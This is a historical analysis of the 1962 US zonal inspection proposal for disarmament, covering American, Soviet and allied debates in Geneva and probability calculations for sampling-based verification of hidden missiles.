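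The agency drafted the outline at the urgent request of the delegation in Geneva. In *Memorandum from Conger to Committee of Principals, April 6*, Conger (1962) circulated a paper listing the unsettled points for a meeting with Kennedy on 6 April. Officials disagreed about whether to cut weapons by broad category or by individual type, how much new production to allow, and whether to abolish the arms of reserve forces, but the paper did not list zones among the unsettled points.

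A week before the outline appeared, the Committee of Principals agreed to cut fixed launching pads along with missiles, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962). Wiesner pointed out that the Soviet Union had produced spare missiles, at least medium-range ones, for its launching pads, so if only missiles were cut, it could keep refilling the pads. A CIA official added that missiles were easier to hide than pads. The change would have helped inspectors in an open zone by giving them something large and immobile to count.

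In the October pamphlet, the agency credited Sohn with originating "zonal inspection" and described the plan as a further attempt to accommodate the view that inspection should be proportionate to disarmament.

### The doubts of the Joint Chiefs of Staff

On 17 April, the day before Dean presented the outline, the Defense Department asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, for their views on parts of it. It sent a second request on 8 May. The Chiefs answered at least three weeks after Dean had presented the zonal proposal in Geneva.

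In a memorandum to the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) held that disarmament would endanger the United States unless retained weapons were fully verified, and that only unhampered inspection could achieve this. They knew that the Soviet Union hated the idea of such inspection, but did not think this justified a concession that put the West's safety in question. They found "no evidence" that the zonal system "as presently conceived" would meet American security needs.

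The Chiefs did not reject zones altogether. They wrote that a zonal system might provide "positive verification" if it allowed rapid and unimpeded inspection of any zone by a well-trained team "fully loyal to the side desiring this inspection". The outline partly met this condition, since it promised free and unimpeded access to selected zones but set no deadline for inspectors to arrive. However, if the Chiefs meant that the United States should be able to enter any zone whenever it liked, no Soviet zone would really have been closed, and little of the compromise would have remained.

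The demand for loyal inspectors was harder to reconcile with the outline, because the other side would select the zone but the inspectors would belong to the International Disarmament Organization. The Chiefs had "grave misgivings" about letting such a body do even the simpler job of verifying reductions, because they thought international control organizations had been completely unable to function in Korea, Vietnam and Laos. They evidently feared that a Soviet veto or an unwilling colleague could keep an international team from doing its work. The agency considered an international staff an advantage, since it would make it almost impossible for one country to distort the inspections for its own benefit. American inspectors would have met the Pentagon's concern, but they were also the most likely to confirm Soviet fears of espionage.

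The timing of inspection was also a problem. The Chiefs wanted the start of disarmament to be a trial period in which the Soviet Union must "conclusively demonstrate good faith", with the later measures of Stage I depending on the result. On Godber's schedule, only ten zones out of 100 would have opened by the end of the first year, so the Americans would have had to judge Soviet good faith when they had the least evidence of it.

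The Chiefs' objections did not change the clause. The United States amended the outline on 6 and 8 August 1962, but these changes concerned the passage from one stage to the next and the limits on arms production. Stevenson attached only these two amendments when he sent the outline to the United Nations that November, as his covering letter explains (Stevenson, 1962, *Question of General and Complete Disarmament*).

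## The Soviet objections and the Western replies

The Americans had designed the zones to ease the Soviet fear of espionage, but on 8 June 1962, seven weeks after presenting them, Dean told the conference that they had apparently failed. He was speaking mainly about a nuclear test ban, and mentioned the zones as one American attempt to meet Soviet worries (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Fifty-Second Meeting*, 1962). He thought the Soviet government saw any international control as an opening for Western spies and regarded military secrecy as a great national asset. He believed that Moscow overrated both the danger of espionage and the amount of secrecy it still had, but he accepted that the fear might be genuine and said it was in some ways as old as the Soviet state.

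### The debate in Geneva

In April, Godber pressed Zorin for an answer on the zones and reminded him that he had promised to study other governments' proposals carefully. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Godber said it was not enough to keep declaring that any check on the remaining forces was espionage, because this put the other delegations in "an impossible position". He also saw a possible opening in Zorin's willingness to have inspectors in factories that had once made missiles or bombers, to stop them from secretly starting again. Godber presumed that Zorin would accept the same for other weapons. But this didn't bring the two sides much closer on zones, because the factory inspectors would be looking only for banned production, while inspectors in a zone would see weapons the state had every right to keep.

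The Soviet Union wanted to avoid disputes over remaining missiles by leaving neither side with any. Under its draft treaty, both sides would destroy every missile, bomber and other vehicle for delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage, while inspectors watched. Zorin had recently agreed to lengthen that stage from 21 months to 24.

E. L. M. Burns, the Canadian delegate, attacked this plan on 6 August (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting*, 1962). He said that the West would not destroy its last missiles until it was certain that the Soviet Union had hidden none. Inspectors might therefore have to search everywhere before the destruction began, and would then learn where every Soviet missile was. Burns asked Zorin how he would resolve this dilemma. Zorin answered that Burns was demanding control before disarmament, and that no country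 would accept this.

The argument about inspecting missiles took up much of a meeting that lasted over three hours. Nobody mentioned zonal inspection, although the Americans had proposed it for this kind of problem.

The non-aligned delegates who spoke that morning did not discuss inspection of missiles either. The Soviet Union had tested a large nuclear weapon in the atmosphere the day before, and Nigeria, Brazil and India all appealed for a test ban. The Nigerian delegate, Mbu, said there was already "enough fish to fry" in seeking one, and that the conference could make no progress on general disarmament without it. Castro of Brazil wanted to give the test ban absolute priority and compared it to a ceasefire. The eight non-aligned states had submitted a joint memorandum on testing in April, which both blocs said they found useful. None of the three delegates offered similar help with the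 dispute over retained weapons.

### Espionage and lists of targets

An inspector who reports the position of a missile site reveals much the same information as a spy would, but with the host government's consent, so calling inspection espionage does not explain why the government should refuse it. Tarabanov, the Bulgarian delegate, gave a better reason in the August debate. Under the American plan, each side would still have 70 per cent of its missiles and bombers after three years. He argued that if an aggressor could find out where the other side's weapons were, it could use its own 70 per cent to destroy them.

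He supported this by citing a speech that McNamara had given at the University of Michigan on 16 June. McNamara had said that if a major attack on the Western alliance led to nuclear war, the United States should mainly target the enemy's military forces, not its civilians. The locations of cities are public, but an attacker has to find missiles before it can destroy them. The Soviet Union therefore had more reason to hide its missile sites if it took McNamara at his word.

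Tarabanov exaggerated what the inspectors would reveal. He said that the sites would be "perfectly well known" to the general staffs of all the participating states in the first stage, but on Godber's reading of the plan, only 30 of 100 zones would be open by the end of that stage. Tarabanov also presented McNamara's plan for answering an attack as a plan for starting a war. But Soviet generals could not rely on the difference between the two, because weapons that can destroy missiles in retaliation can also strike first.

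Burns had addressed this objection earlier in the same meeting, before Tarabanov spoke. He said the Soviet Union would also learn where Western rockets were, so he thought the objection amounted to a claim that only the West could ever be an aggressor. But the Soviet Union had more secrecy to lose. In his June speech, Dean had described the American press, radio and television, and Americans' freedom to travel, as powerful independent checks on their government. He suggested that this was why the Soviet Union might honestly not worry much about verification.

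The Soviet objection also predated the zonal plan. In its proposals of 10 May 1955, the Soviet Union had argued that states which distrusted each other would not let inspectors into plants basic to their security, and that inspectors could not find secretly made nuclear weapons anyway. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) quotes the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, as saying the next day that it was "possible to have controllers, but not to exert control". By August 1957 Zorin was accusing the United States of designing its inspection proposals to help prepare an aggressive war. If the Soviet government believed this, being allowed to draw the zone boundaries itself would hardly have reassured it.

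### Khrushchev and the rocket bases

Khrushchev discussed the zones on 25 July 1962 with Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, who was about to leave Moscow. They talked for two hours in the morning and three more in the afternoon at Khrushchev's country house. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes Thompson's telegram about the conversation.

Thompson told Khrushchev he could not understand why the Soviet Union had not seriously considered the zonal plan, which was meant to respect its secrecy and keep inspection in proportion to disarmament. He called the Soviet attitude to secrecy an obsession based on an outdated analysis. He cited Telstar, a communications satellite launched that month, as a sign that the world was shrinking, and said that any advantage secrecy gave the Soviet Union would not last. Khrushchev conceded that his side might attach too much importance to secrecy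 but said the American military was obsessed with acquiring information. He repeatedly brought up the U-2, the American spy plane, and said that sending it across the frontier was essentially an act of war.

Khrushchev objected to the zones, saying that the Soviet Union had a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans, who knew where they were, could easily arrange to inspect them all. Thompson replied that if disarmament in the first stage was 30 per cent, inspectors could enter only 30 per cent of the zones. Khrushchev did not seem convinced.

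Thompson's reply did not answer the objection, because 30 per cent of the zones could contain every base. Suppose the Soviet Union has 80 missile launchers in eight of its 100 zones, with ten in each. The treaty requires it to declare how many launchers each zone holds, so the United States knows which eight zones contain them. In the first year, the Soviet Union destroys eight launchers and opens ten zones. The United States chooses the eight with launchers and two others. Inspectors can then locate all 72 remaining launchers, in return for a cut of 10 per cent.

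The result depends on letting the other side choose the zones, which Godber had presented as part of the plan. If the ten zones were drawn at random, they would contain 0.8 launcher zones on average, and inspectors would find about seven launchers. The table follows the example through the later stages, assuming that the Soviet Union cuts the same share of launchers in each of the eight launcher zones.

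| Point in the process | Zones open | Launchers kept | Launchers located if the rival chooses | Launchers located on average in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 10 | 72 | 72 | 7.2 |
| End of year 2 | 20 | 64 | 64 | 12.8 |
| End of year 3 (end of Stage I) | 30 | 56 | 56 | 16.8 |
| End of Stage II | 65 | 28 | 28 | 18.2 |

### Choosing zones or drawing lots

Drawing the zones at random would have answered much of Khrushchev's objection. Even if the Americans already knew from their own intelligence which zones contained bases, they could not have used that knowledge to influence the draw. On average, inspecting a given share of the zones would have exposed the same share of the launchers, however tightly the launchers were clustered.

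The average leaves out some risk, though. In the example there is a 42 per cent chance that none of the launcher zones opens in the first year, and an 18 per cent chance that two or more do. The chance that all eight open by the end of Stage I is only about three in 100,000. A country with all its launchers in one zone would run a bigger risk, with a 10 per cent chance of exposing its whole force in the first year.

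Under a random draw, the Americans could no longer send inspectors to a place that looked suspicious, and they might wait years before anyone visited a missile base. Sohn also expected a state to spread its weapons evenly for fear of which zone its rival would pick, and a random draw would remove that reason.

Drawing the boundaries differently might have preserved the Americans' choice of zone. If the Soviet Union divided its territory into eight zones with one missile base in each, the Americans would gain nothing by choosing one over another, at least as far as launchers were concerned. But the Soviet Union covered about 22.4 million square kilometres, so each zone would average 2.8 million, about the size of Argentina. With 100 zones, the average would be a little smaller than the United Kingdom. The larger zones would be much harder to search and harder still to seal. The Soviet Union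 could make more zones by running boundaries through the bases, but then inspectors at one end of a base would be close to launchers they were not supposed to see.

Zones with equal numbers of launchers would still have unequal numbers of other weapons. Submarines are in ports, and an army facing Western Europe keeps many of its tanks in the west. The outline covered ten categories of weapons, and no map could divide them all evenly. The Americans could pick the zone with most of the submarines, even if it held only an eighth of the launchers.

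Negotiators could instead have kept 100 zones and let the Americans choose at most one of the eight launcher zones in the first year and two by the end of the second. The Americans could then have chosen which base to visit, but could not have visited them all at once. But each important type of weapon would have needed its own limit, and an inspector admitted to a zone for its tanks might see its launchers as well.

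Thompson does not mention a random draw or any of these limits in his telegram. He defended the plan by citing the share of zones that would open, so Khrushchev never had to say whether a better selection method would have changed his mind.

### Thirty per cent of an unknown total

Thompson also pointed out that the Soviet Union would keep 70 per cent of its missiles in the first stage. Khrushchev replied that the Americans would have to know the total to know what a 30 per cent reduction was. Thompson said this would not require inspecting all the missiles, but Khrushchev dismissed the argument.

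Khrushchev was right that inspectors can't check a percentage cut without knowing the total. But the zone declarations would have supplied a total, and Thompson was right that inspectors could test it without visiting every base. A false total might go undetected for a while, but the risk of being caught would grow as more zones were opened.

The Soviet draft avoided this problem only for missiles, which it would have abolished all at once. On 16 July, nine days before the conversation, the Soviet delegation had amended the draft to cut conventional arms by 30 per cent in the first stage. Anyone checking that cut would need to know how many tanks and guns there were at the start. Khrushchev's objection therefore applied to his own government's plan too, although the number of Soviet tanks was probably a less sensitive secret than the number of missiles that could reach the United States.

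### Soviet missiles and American bases abroad

Khrushchev told Thompson that the essence of the disarmament problem was that the Americans wanted to take away the weapon the Soviet Union could use to hit them, while keeping their overseas bases to use against it. Soviet bombers had to cross an ocean or the Arctic to reach the United States, while American aircraft could fly from much closer bases in Europe and Asia. Long-range missiles made up for some of this disadvantage.

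Thompson's answer that the Soviet Union would keep 70 per cent of its missiles did not deal with the bases. The outline left those until Stage II, when states would dismantle an agreed number. Zonal inspection would have done little about them either, because each state was to divide its own territory. An American air base in Turkey would be outside the American zones, so inspectors could reach it only if Turkey had zones of its own. Zorin had made a similar complaint in 1957 about the inspection zones proposed then.

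The Soviet draft went to the opposite extreme and would have closed all foreign bases and sent all foreign troops home in the first stage. Burns objected that this would confine American forces to North America, without the aircraft or ships to operate at a distance, while the Soviet army remained close to Western Europe. Zorin disputed his count of the forces on each side and reminded him that Turkey alone had 500,000 men facing the Soviet Union. Neither side wanted to give up its geographical advantage first, and agreeing on how to inspect the missiles would not have solved this problem.

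Equal percentage cuts also affect unequal arsenals differently. In the UN General Assembly that autumn, a delegate defending the Soviet plan argued that the United States had several thousand vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, so a cut of 30 per cent would scarcely affect its ability to launch a surprise attack. If the United States had 3,000 and the Soviet Union had 80, the cut would leave them with 2,100 and 56. The ratio would be the same, but the Soviet Union would have fewer missiles that might survive an attack, and the United States would still have far more weapons than it needed to aim at them. If inspectors also located some of the 56, even fewer would be likely to survive.

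By then the Soviet Union had changed its own plan. In September 1962 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the two powers keep a limited number of missiles on their own territory until the end of the second stage. Clemens and Griffiths thought that such changes narrowed the gap between the two sides, although they also thought every comprehensive Soviet plan from 1957 to 1962 was full of one-sided measures that would have crippled Western security. The change also weakened the Soviet case against zonal inspection, because somebody would have to check that neither side had kept more missiles than the plan allowed.

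### What happens if the treaty fails

A state that regrets giving up missiles can build more, but it cannot make its rival forget where its remaining ones are. If the treaty broke down, a government could expel the inspectors and close the zones, but its rival would still have their reports. Burns knew how easily observers could be expelled, because he had seen United Nations observers in Palestine removed by force from places they were supposed to supervise when one of the parties did not want them there.

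Suppose the treaty in the 80-launcher example collapses at the end of Stage I, when the Soviet Union has 56 launchers left. If the zones were drawn at random, inspectors have probably located about 17 of them, and 39 are still hidden. If the Americans chose the zones, none are hidden. The Soviet Union could rebuild the 24 launchers it destroyed, and the United States could rebuild its own. Moving the fixed launchers that inspectors had located to new sites would take years, but mobile missiles could be hidden again much sooner.

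Zorin came close to making this argument on 6 August. He warned that if inspectors could look everywhere before disarmament began, the West might decide that destroying its weapons was not worthwhile. The inspectors would go home, and the West would strike the missiles they had found. But he was attacking Burns's demand for a complete search before any weapons were destroyed, not zonal inspection. The telegram does not record Khrushchev raising the point with Thompson. Tarabanov's objection did not depend on the treaty failing, because he thought an aggressor might use the inspectors' information while it was still in force.

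The zonal plan partly answered Zorin, because the West would have to destroy weapons as the zones opened and so could not inspect everything and then refuse to disarm. The answer was weak, however, if the rival chose the zones. In the example, the United States could locate every Soviet launcher after giving up a tenth of its own weapons, and then withdraw.

Thompson's point about Telstar offers another reply, that if satellites were going to reveal the missile sites anyway, the Soviet Union would lose little by letting inspectors reveal them first. Khrushchev did not accept this. He told Thompson that he was now more worried about the use of outer space than about planes, but that essential information could always be hidden. His own people had shown him photographs, probably from satellites, in which he could see airfields, factories and even aircraft, but not what the aircraft were for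 or what the factories made. He also thought rocket bases could be camouflaged like anything else.

### Hiding weakness

Khrushchev said the Americans already knew where his rocket bases were, yet he objected to inspectors visiting them. Thompson suggested a reason in a second telegram, sent from Copenhagen on 28 July on his way home. He wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, "but probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness". He was explaining why Khrushchev would allow few or no inspections under a test ban, but the explanation fits Khrushchev's objection to zonal inspection at least as well.

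In public, the Soviet Union and its allies claimed to be ahead, although Khrushchev had just told the American ambassador that his rocket bases were limited in number. On 3 August the Romanian delegate in Geneva claimed that the socialist side had an "undisputed superiority" in intercontinental missiles. Three days later Zorin said that the Soviet Union had superiority in nuclear delivery vehicles and was offering to destroy them anyway. Burns remarked that if both sides thought they were ahead, an impartial observer would probably conclude that they were about equal.

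The American government had good reason to think that they were not. In September 1961 its intelligence agencies, using Corona satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. A month later Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Khrushchev could no longer hope to keep his weakness secret from Washington, although he may have underestimated how much the Americans had seen. Thompson thought that telling him about American intelligence capabilities might help the negotiations, once the two governments had got past their quarrel over Berlin.

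But China, the Soviet allies and the non-aligned states might also hear of any total the Soviet government declared. Soviet officials could deny an American claim that their country was behind, but it would be much harder to deny a total that their own government had declared and international inspectors had confirmed. Khrushchev had also decided by then to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, where they could reach the United States and make up for some of the shortage at home. He had little reason to reveal the size of that shortage while he was trying to reduce it.

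This makes the zonal declarations as much of a problem as the inspectors. A random draw or a better map would have hidden the location of most Soviet launchers but not their number, because the Soviet Union would have had to declare how many were in each zone at the start of the first year. If Thompson was right about Khrushchev's motives, changing the method of selection would not have been enough.

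Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the conflict between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each state is complying, but the same monitoring can make a state easier to attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, both will keep arming, even though they would save money by stopping. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War.

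Their account fits the dispute over missile sites better than the dispute over missile numbers. Khrushchev's small missile total was dangerous to him both because it made the Soviet Union easier to attack and because it weakened his position in political disputes such as the one over Berlin. A government that is bluffing about its strength may refuse to reveal how many missiles it has even if nobody intends to attack it.

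For missile sites, the zones were an attempt to find an amount of inspection both sides could tolerate. In the summer of 1962 the Joint Chiefs doubted that the zonal system would show them enough, while Khrushchev feared that it could expose all his rocket bases. In the example, a random draw cuts the number of launchers located in the first year from 72 to about seven, which would have made the plan safer for Khrushchev. It would also have made the plan less useful to the Chiefs, who would have had a 42 per cent chance of inspecting no missile base that year.

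## What inspecting a sample of zones could detect

If inspectors opened ten zones out of 100 and found exactly what the state had declared, its figures for the other 90 would become more believable. The size of that increase depends on how likely an inspection of ten zones was to expose a cheating state. The outline does not include this probability, but it can be found with a short calculation.

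### The detection formula

Suppose a state has *N* zones and has hidden undeclared weapons in *v* of them. Inspectors open *k* zones. To keep the calculation simple, assume that they choose the zones at random, that they find any hidden weapons in a zone they open, and that nobody moves weapons in the meantime.

The state escapes only if all *k* opened zones come from the *N* − *v* zones where it has hidden nothing. Write C(*N*, *k*) for the number of ways of choosing *k* zones out of *N*. All these choices are equally likely, and C(*N* − *v*, *k*) of them miss every hidden weapon. The detection probability is therefore:

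*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *v*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

For example, suppose weapons are hidden in five of 100 zones and inspectors open ten at random. The first of the five has a 90 in 100 chance of staying closed. If it does, the second has an 89 in 99 chance, and so on down to 86 in 96 for the fifth. Multiplying the five fractions gives a 58 per cent chance that all five stay closed, so inspectors have a 42 per cent chance of finding weapons in at least one.

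| Zones opened out of 100 | Weapons hidden in 1 zone | Weapons hidden in 5 zones | Weapons hidden in 10 zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (end of year 1) | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 20 (end of year 2) | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 30 (end of Stage I) | 30% | 84% | 98% |
| 65 (end of Stage II) | 65% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The total number of zones makes little difference if the share opened stays the same. With 1,000 zones, 100 of them opened and weapons hidden in five, the probability of opening at least one of those five is 41 per cent instead of 42.

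The right-hand columns show why sampling was appealing. But Finkelstein pointed out in November 1962 that a state, unlike a batch of factory goods, might try to beat the sampling system.

### Hiding everything in one zone

If a state hid 200 missiles across ten zones, with 20 in each, inspectors who opened ten of the 100 zones would have a 67 per cent chance of finding some. If it hid all 200 in one zone, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. Each extra hiding place gives the inspectors another chance to find missiles, so under these assumptions the state does best to use only one zone. The detection probability is then *k*/*N*, the share of zones opened.

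On average, inspectors would find 20 missiles whether the state spread them across the zones or hid them all in one. If they were spread out, inspectors would probably find a few, whereas if they were all in one zone, inspectors would have a small chance of finding all of them and would otherwise find none. A state hiding missiles probably fears being caught at all more than losing many missiles, so it would prefer the single zone.

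This weakens Wiesner's argument in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that a search system only needed a high probability of finding one or a few hidden missiles if a substantial number existed. He concluded that inspectors could use random sampling and that keeping a sizeable hidden force would be very risky. That is true of a force scattered over many zones, but 200 missiles in a single zone are no more likely to be found than two.

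Wiesner also relied on checks other than zones, however, and a large secret force would be hard to build in one place. Melman estimated in 1958 that an intercontinental missile took about 400,000 hours of labour, including work on its materials and components. At that rate, 200 missiles would occupy 40,000 people for a year. A ballistic missile also had 20,000 to 30,000 parts, so inspectors would need to watch only a few of the many points where a secret programme might be noticed. Under the outline, inspectors could visit declared factories even in closed zones.

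If the factory inspectors had an independent 30 per cent chance of discovering the programme, the overall chance of discovery in the first year would rise from 10 to 37 per cent. But the inspectors would be little help in finding missiles that a state had built before the treaty and left out of its declaration. One of the teams that Melman asked to devise ways to evade inspection thought a state could have secret weapons fully in place while the inspection system was still being set up.

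### Random draws and suspicions

When the inspectors draw zones at random and each has a one in ten chance of being opened, no hiding place is safer than any other. If they always opened the zones with the most declared weapons, the state could hide its missiles in a zone where it had declared none. If the state picks its hiding place at random and leaks nothing, the inspectors cannot do better than one in ten by choosing zones some other way.

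Intelligence would change the odds. If the other side had reason to think the missiles were in one of 20 zones, it could open ten of those zones. It would then have an even chance of finding the missiles if it was right and no chance if it was wrong. It could hedge by opening five of the 20 suspected zones and five drawn at random from the remaining 95, which would give it a 29 per cent chance if its suspicion was right and a 5 per cent chance if it was wrong.

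The Inspection Study Group thought intelligence could guide the inspectors, but only as far as governments could use it without revealing their sources. If inspectors went straight to a hidden base, its owners would infer that an informant had revealed it or a satellite had seen it. The group also doubted that intelligence would justify a smaller inspection effort, though intelligence could make a given effort a more effective deterrent.

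### Visits that run out

Mathematicians began to treat inspection as a game between two opponents at about the same time. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces this branch of game theory to the arms control problems of the 1960s. One early paper came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who could examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Dresher worked out how best to use those inspections against an opponent who might tamper with whatever the inspector sampled.

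*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) restates and extends Dresher's game. The game lasts for *n* periods, and the inspector can visit in *m* of them. The other player can count the visits and can commit one violation, which a visit in the same period always detects. In the basic version, the inspector gains 1 for catching a violation, loses 1 for missing it and scores 0 if there is none.

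With two periods and one visit, an inspector who tosses a coin to decide when to visit loses half a point on average against a patient violator. The violator does nothing in the first period and sees whether the inspector comes. Half the time the inspector does, which leaves no visit for the second period, and the violator can safely violate then. The other half of the time, the violator stays honest.

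The inspector's best strategy is to visit in the first period with a probability of one third. A violator who waits then finds the visit used up a third of the time. One who cheats at once succeeds two thirds of the time and is caught the other third. The inspector loses a third of a point on average in both cases. With 12 months and three visits, the best probability of a visit in the first month is 22 per cent. This is slightly less than the 25 per cent of an even spread, because unused visits deter cheating.

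The inspector's best strategy in von Stengel's version depends only on how many periods and visits remain, even if the other side can commit several violations of different value. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last one yields enough for a bomb. Inspectors can follow this strategy without knowing whether they have missed a theft. He also found that an inspector who can commit to the random schedule in advance does better, since the other side will then obey the rules as long as any visits remain.

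The timing of inspections matters more for some violations than others. Missiles that sit in the same closed zone all year are just as likely to be found whether inspectors open their ten zones in January or spread them over the year. But a short violation in a closed zone, such as a secret test or a transfer of weapons, is safe from discovery that year once inspectors have opened the tenth zone. Inspectors would do better to save some of their choices for later in the year, though the outline's "agreed timetable" might have prevented this.

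Schelling and Halperin, in the passage that Finkelstein quotes, add that a state might create suspicious evidence so that inspectors used their limited visits on false alarms. This works only when inspectors choose where to go based on suspicion, so it would not affect a random draw.

### Searching a zone

Real inspectors would not find everything in a zone the size of the United Kingdom. If they had a 50 per cent chance of finding missiles hidden in a zone they inspected, the probability of detection in the first year would fall from 10 to 5 per cent for missiles in one zone, and from 67 to 41 per cent for missiles in ten zones.

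Inspectors with a limited staff would have to choose between searching a few zones thoroughly and searching more zones lightly. Suppose a base is hidden in one of 100 zones, and there are enough staff for ten full teams, each certain to find a base in the zone it searches. Those teams would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If the staff were split into 20 half-size teams, the chance would rise to 14 per cent if each team found a base in its zone seven times in ten, but fall to 6 per cent if it succeeded only three times in ten. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* reaches a similar result for an inspector dividing resources between two states. The inspector should spread the effort if each extra unit adds less than the one before, and concentrate it on one state chosen at random if each extra unit adds more.

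If searches are weak, a state could also do better by spreading its hidden weapons across many zones than by putting them all in one. Inspectors counting hundreds of weapons might dismiss a discrepancy of two as a clerical error. A state that knew this could hide two missiles in each of 100 zones, 200 in all, without any zone looking suspicious.

The count would mean little if the two sides disagreed about what they were counting. The Inspection Study Group complained that the Soviet Union had evaded the purpose of earlier declarations to international bodies by using special names for equipment that nobody could match with the usual names. It wanted declarations to list every designation of each weapon and to give locations by name and geographic coordinates.

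Nobody knew how well inspectors would be able to search a zone. Foster sent the group's report to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, on 31 August 1962, four months after the United States had proposed zones in Geneva. He called it the most thorough study of inspection so far, though only "a beginning", and said its estimate of the inspection needed for a zonal plan was only illustrative. The group thought existing technology could support an arms control agreement, but it was struck by how little anyone knew about what the equipment could do. It wanted inspectors to test the equipment in the field, singly and in combination. Until then, nobody could say what the minimum level of inspection was, and the group suspected that its own proposals were more thorough than necessary.

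The report did not work out detection probabilities either. It calls zonal inspection "itself a form of sampling", and a footnote adds that the group had not addressed the technical problem of statistical sampling. The group was more interested in another kind of sampling, in which inspectors concentrate on the components essential to making or using a weapon. It warned against writing a treaty that limited inspection to those components, because a state could always find a technical way round the limit.

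### Moving missiles and sealing zones

Moving hidden missiles at random among the closed zones would not help a state. In the first year, the missiles have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection. In the second, inspectors open ten of the remaining 90 zones, so the chance is 80 in 90, and in the third it is 70 in 80. The chance of escaping detection in all three years is the product of these, 70 per cent, the same as if the missiles had never moved.

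The outline kept inspected zones open. If inspectors had closed them and never returned, a state could have moved its missiles there after the first year, and the chance of finding them would have stayed at 10 per cent. If inspectors had closed them but drawn ten zones from all 100 every year, the chance of finding the missiles at least once in three years would have been 27 per cent, close to the 30 per cent chance with zones kept open.

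The greatest danger is that missiles leave a selected zone before the inspectors have sealed it. The Inspection Study Group rejected guarding every boundary, and a rough calculation shows why. If the Soviet Union had been a square divided into 100 equal squares, each zone would have had a perimeter of about 1,900 kilometres, while the boundaries between zones would have totalled about 85,000. Most of that length would have crossed empty country, so in practice the inspectors would have been watching roads, railways, rivers and airfields. The group expected that sealing even one zone would take many people, and it made reducing that number a research priority.

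Smaller zones would be easier to search, but covering the same area would mean sealing more boundary. Opening ten of the 100 squares means sealing up to 19,000 kilometres. Opening 100 out of 1,000 smaller squares covers the same area and gives the same 10 per cent chance of finding missiles hidden in one zone, but the boundary to seal is about 60,000 kilometres.

The seal around a zone could be imperfect, as the group asked only that it catch enough of the illegal traffic to deter evasion. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of noticing each missile on its way out, and a state moved 20 of them separately, they would notice at least one with a probability of 88 per cent. With 200 missiles, they would be almost certain to. The state could improve its odds by sending them all in one convoy, although a convoy is easier to see from the air. Hiding everything in one zone makes it less likely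 that inspectors will choose a zone with something hidden in it, but if they do choose that zone, the state has the most to move.

Gerrymandering, which worried the group, also affects the odds of detection. When zones are picked at random, a large zone is no more likely to be opened than a small one. A state could therefore draw 99 small zones and one enormous, forested one, and hide its missiles in the enormous one. That zone would have only a one in ten chance of being opened in the first year, and if it were opened, inspectors would have far more ground to search and more roads to close.

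### How much a hidden stock matters

If a state weighs its possible gain and loss by their likelihood, a 10 per cent chance of detection in the first year will deter it only if it would lose more than nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. By the end of Stage II, with 65 zones open, a loss slightly more than half the gain would be enough.

But the gain is small at first. The table shows a state that started with 1,000 declared missiles, hid another 200 in one zone, and reduced the declared ones in step with the opening of zones, as Godber proposed.

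| Point in the process | Zones open | Declared missiles left | Hidden missiles as a share of declared ones | Chance that the hidden missiles are still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 10 | 900 | 22% | 90% |
| End of Stage I | 30 | 700 | 29% | 70% |
| End of Stage II | 65 | 350 | 57% | 35% |
| Late in Stage III | 95 | 50 | 400% | 5% |
| End of Stage III | 100 | 0 | no limit | 0% |

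Multiplying the last two columns gives 20 per cent in every row before the final one. The value of the hidden missiles rises at exactly the rate that their chance of surviving undiscovered falls. If the danger from a hidden stock is proportional to its size relative to the declared arsenal, Godber's one-for-one match keeps the average danger constant, so the low coverage of the first year is no worse than the high coverage of the sixth. A state that hides missiles early also has to keep them hidden through every later draw, or get rid of them.

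The danger probably grows faster than that near the end. A state with 900 missiles can still retaliate against one with 1,100, but a state with none cannot retaliate against one with 200. This strengthens the case for opening zones faster in the later stages. Missed detections would also matter more then. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of overlooking the 200 missiles in an open zone, that chance would remain after all 100 zones were open and the other side had no missiles left.

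To avoid this, Wiesner argued in his Daedalus essay that, until confidence in inspection was high, each side should keep a force of missiles that the other could not destroy in a surprise attack. The smallest safe size for that force depended on how many missiles a state could hide, so better inspection would allow smaller forces. The two sides could begin with modest inspection and perhaps 200 to 500 missiles each, then reduce them as they came to trust the system. He suggested using Sohn's territorial method to match the level of inspection to the size of the forces, with the inspecting authority choosing each new area unpredictably.

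Wiesner illustrated the safety of such a force with the example of 200 missiles in underground shelters that could withstand a pressure of 300 pounds per square inch. He calculated that an attacker whose missiles had a median miss of one mile would need 1,000 of them to have a 90 per cent chance of reducing the 200 to ten. The attacker would be allowed 200 missiles of its own, so it would have to hide the other 800, and Wiesner thought inspectors could easily detect a build-up of that size.

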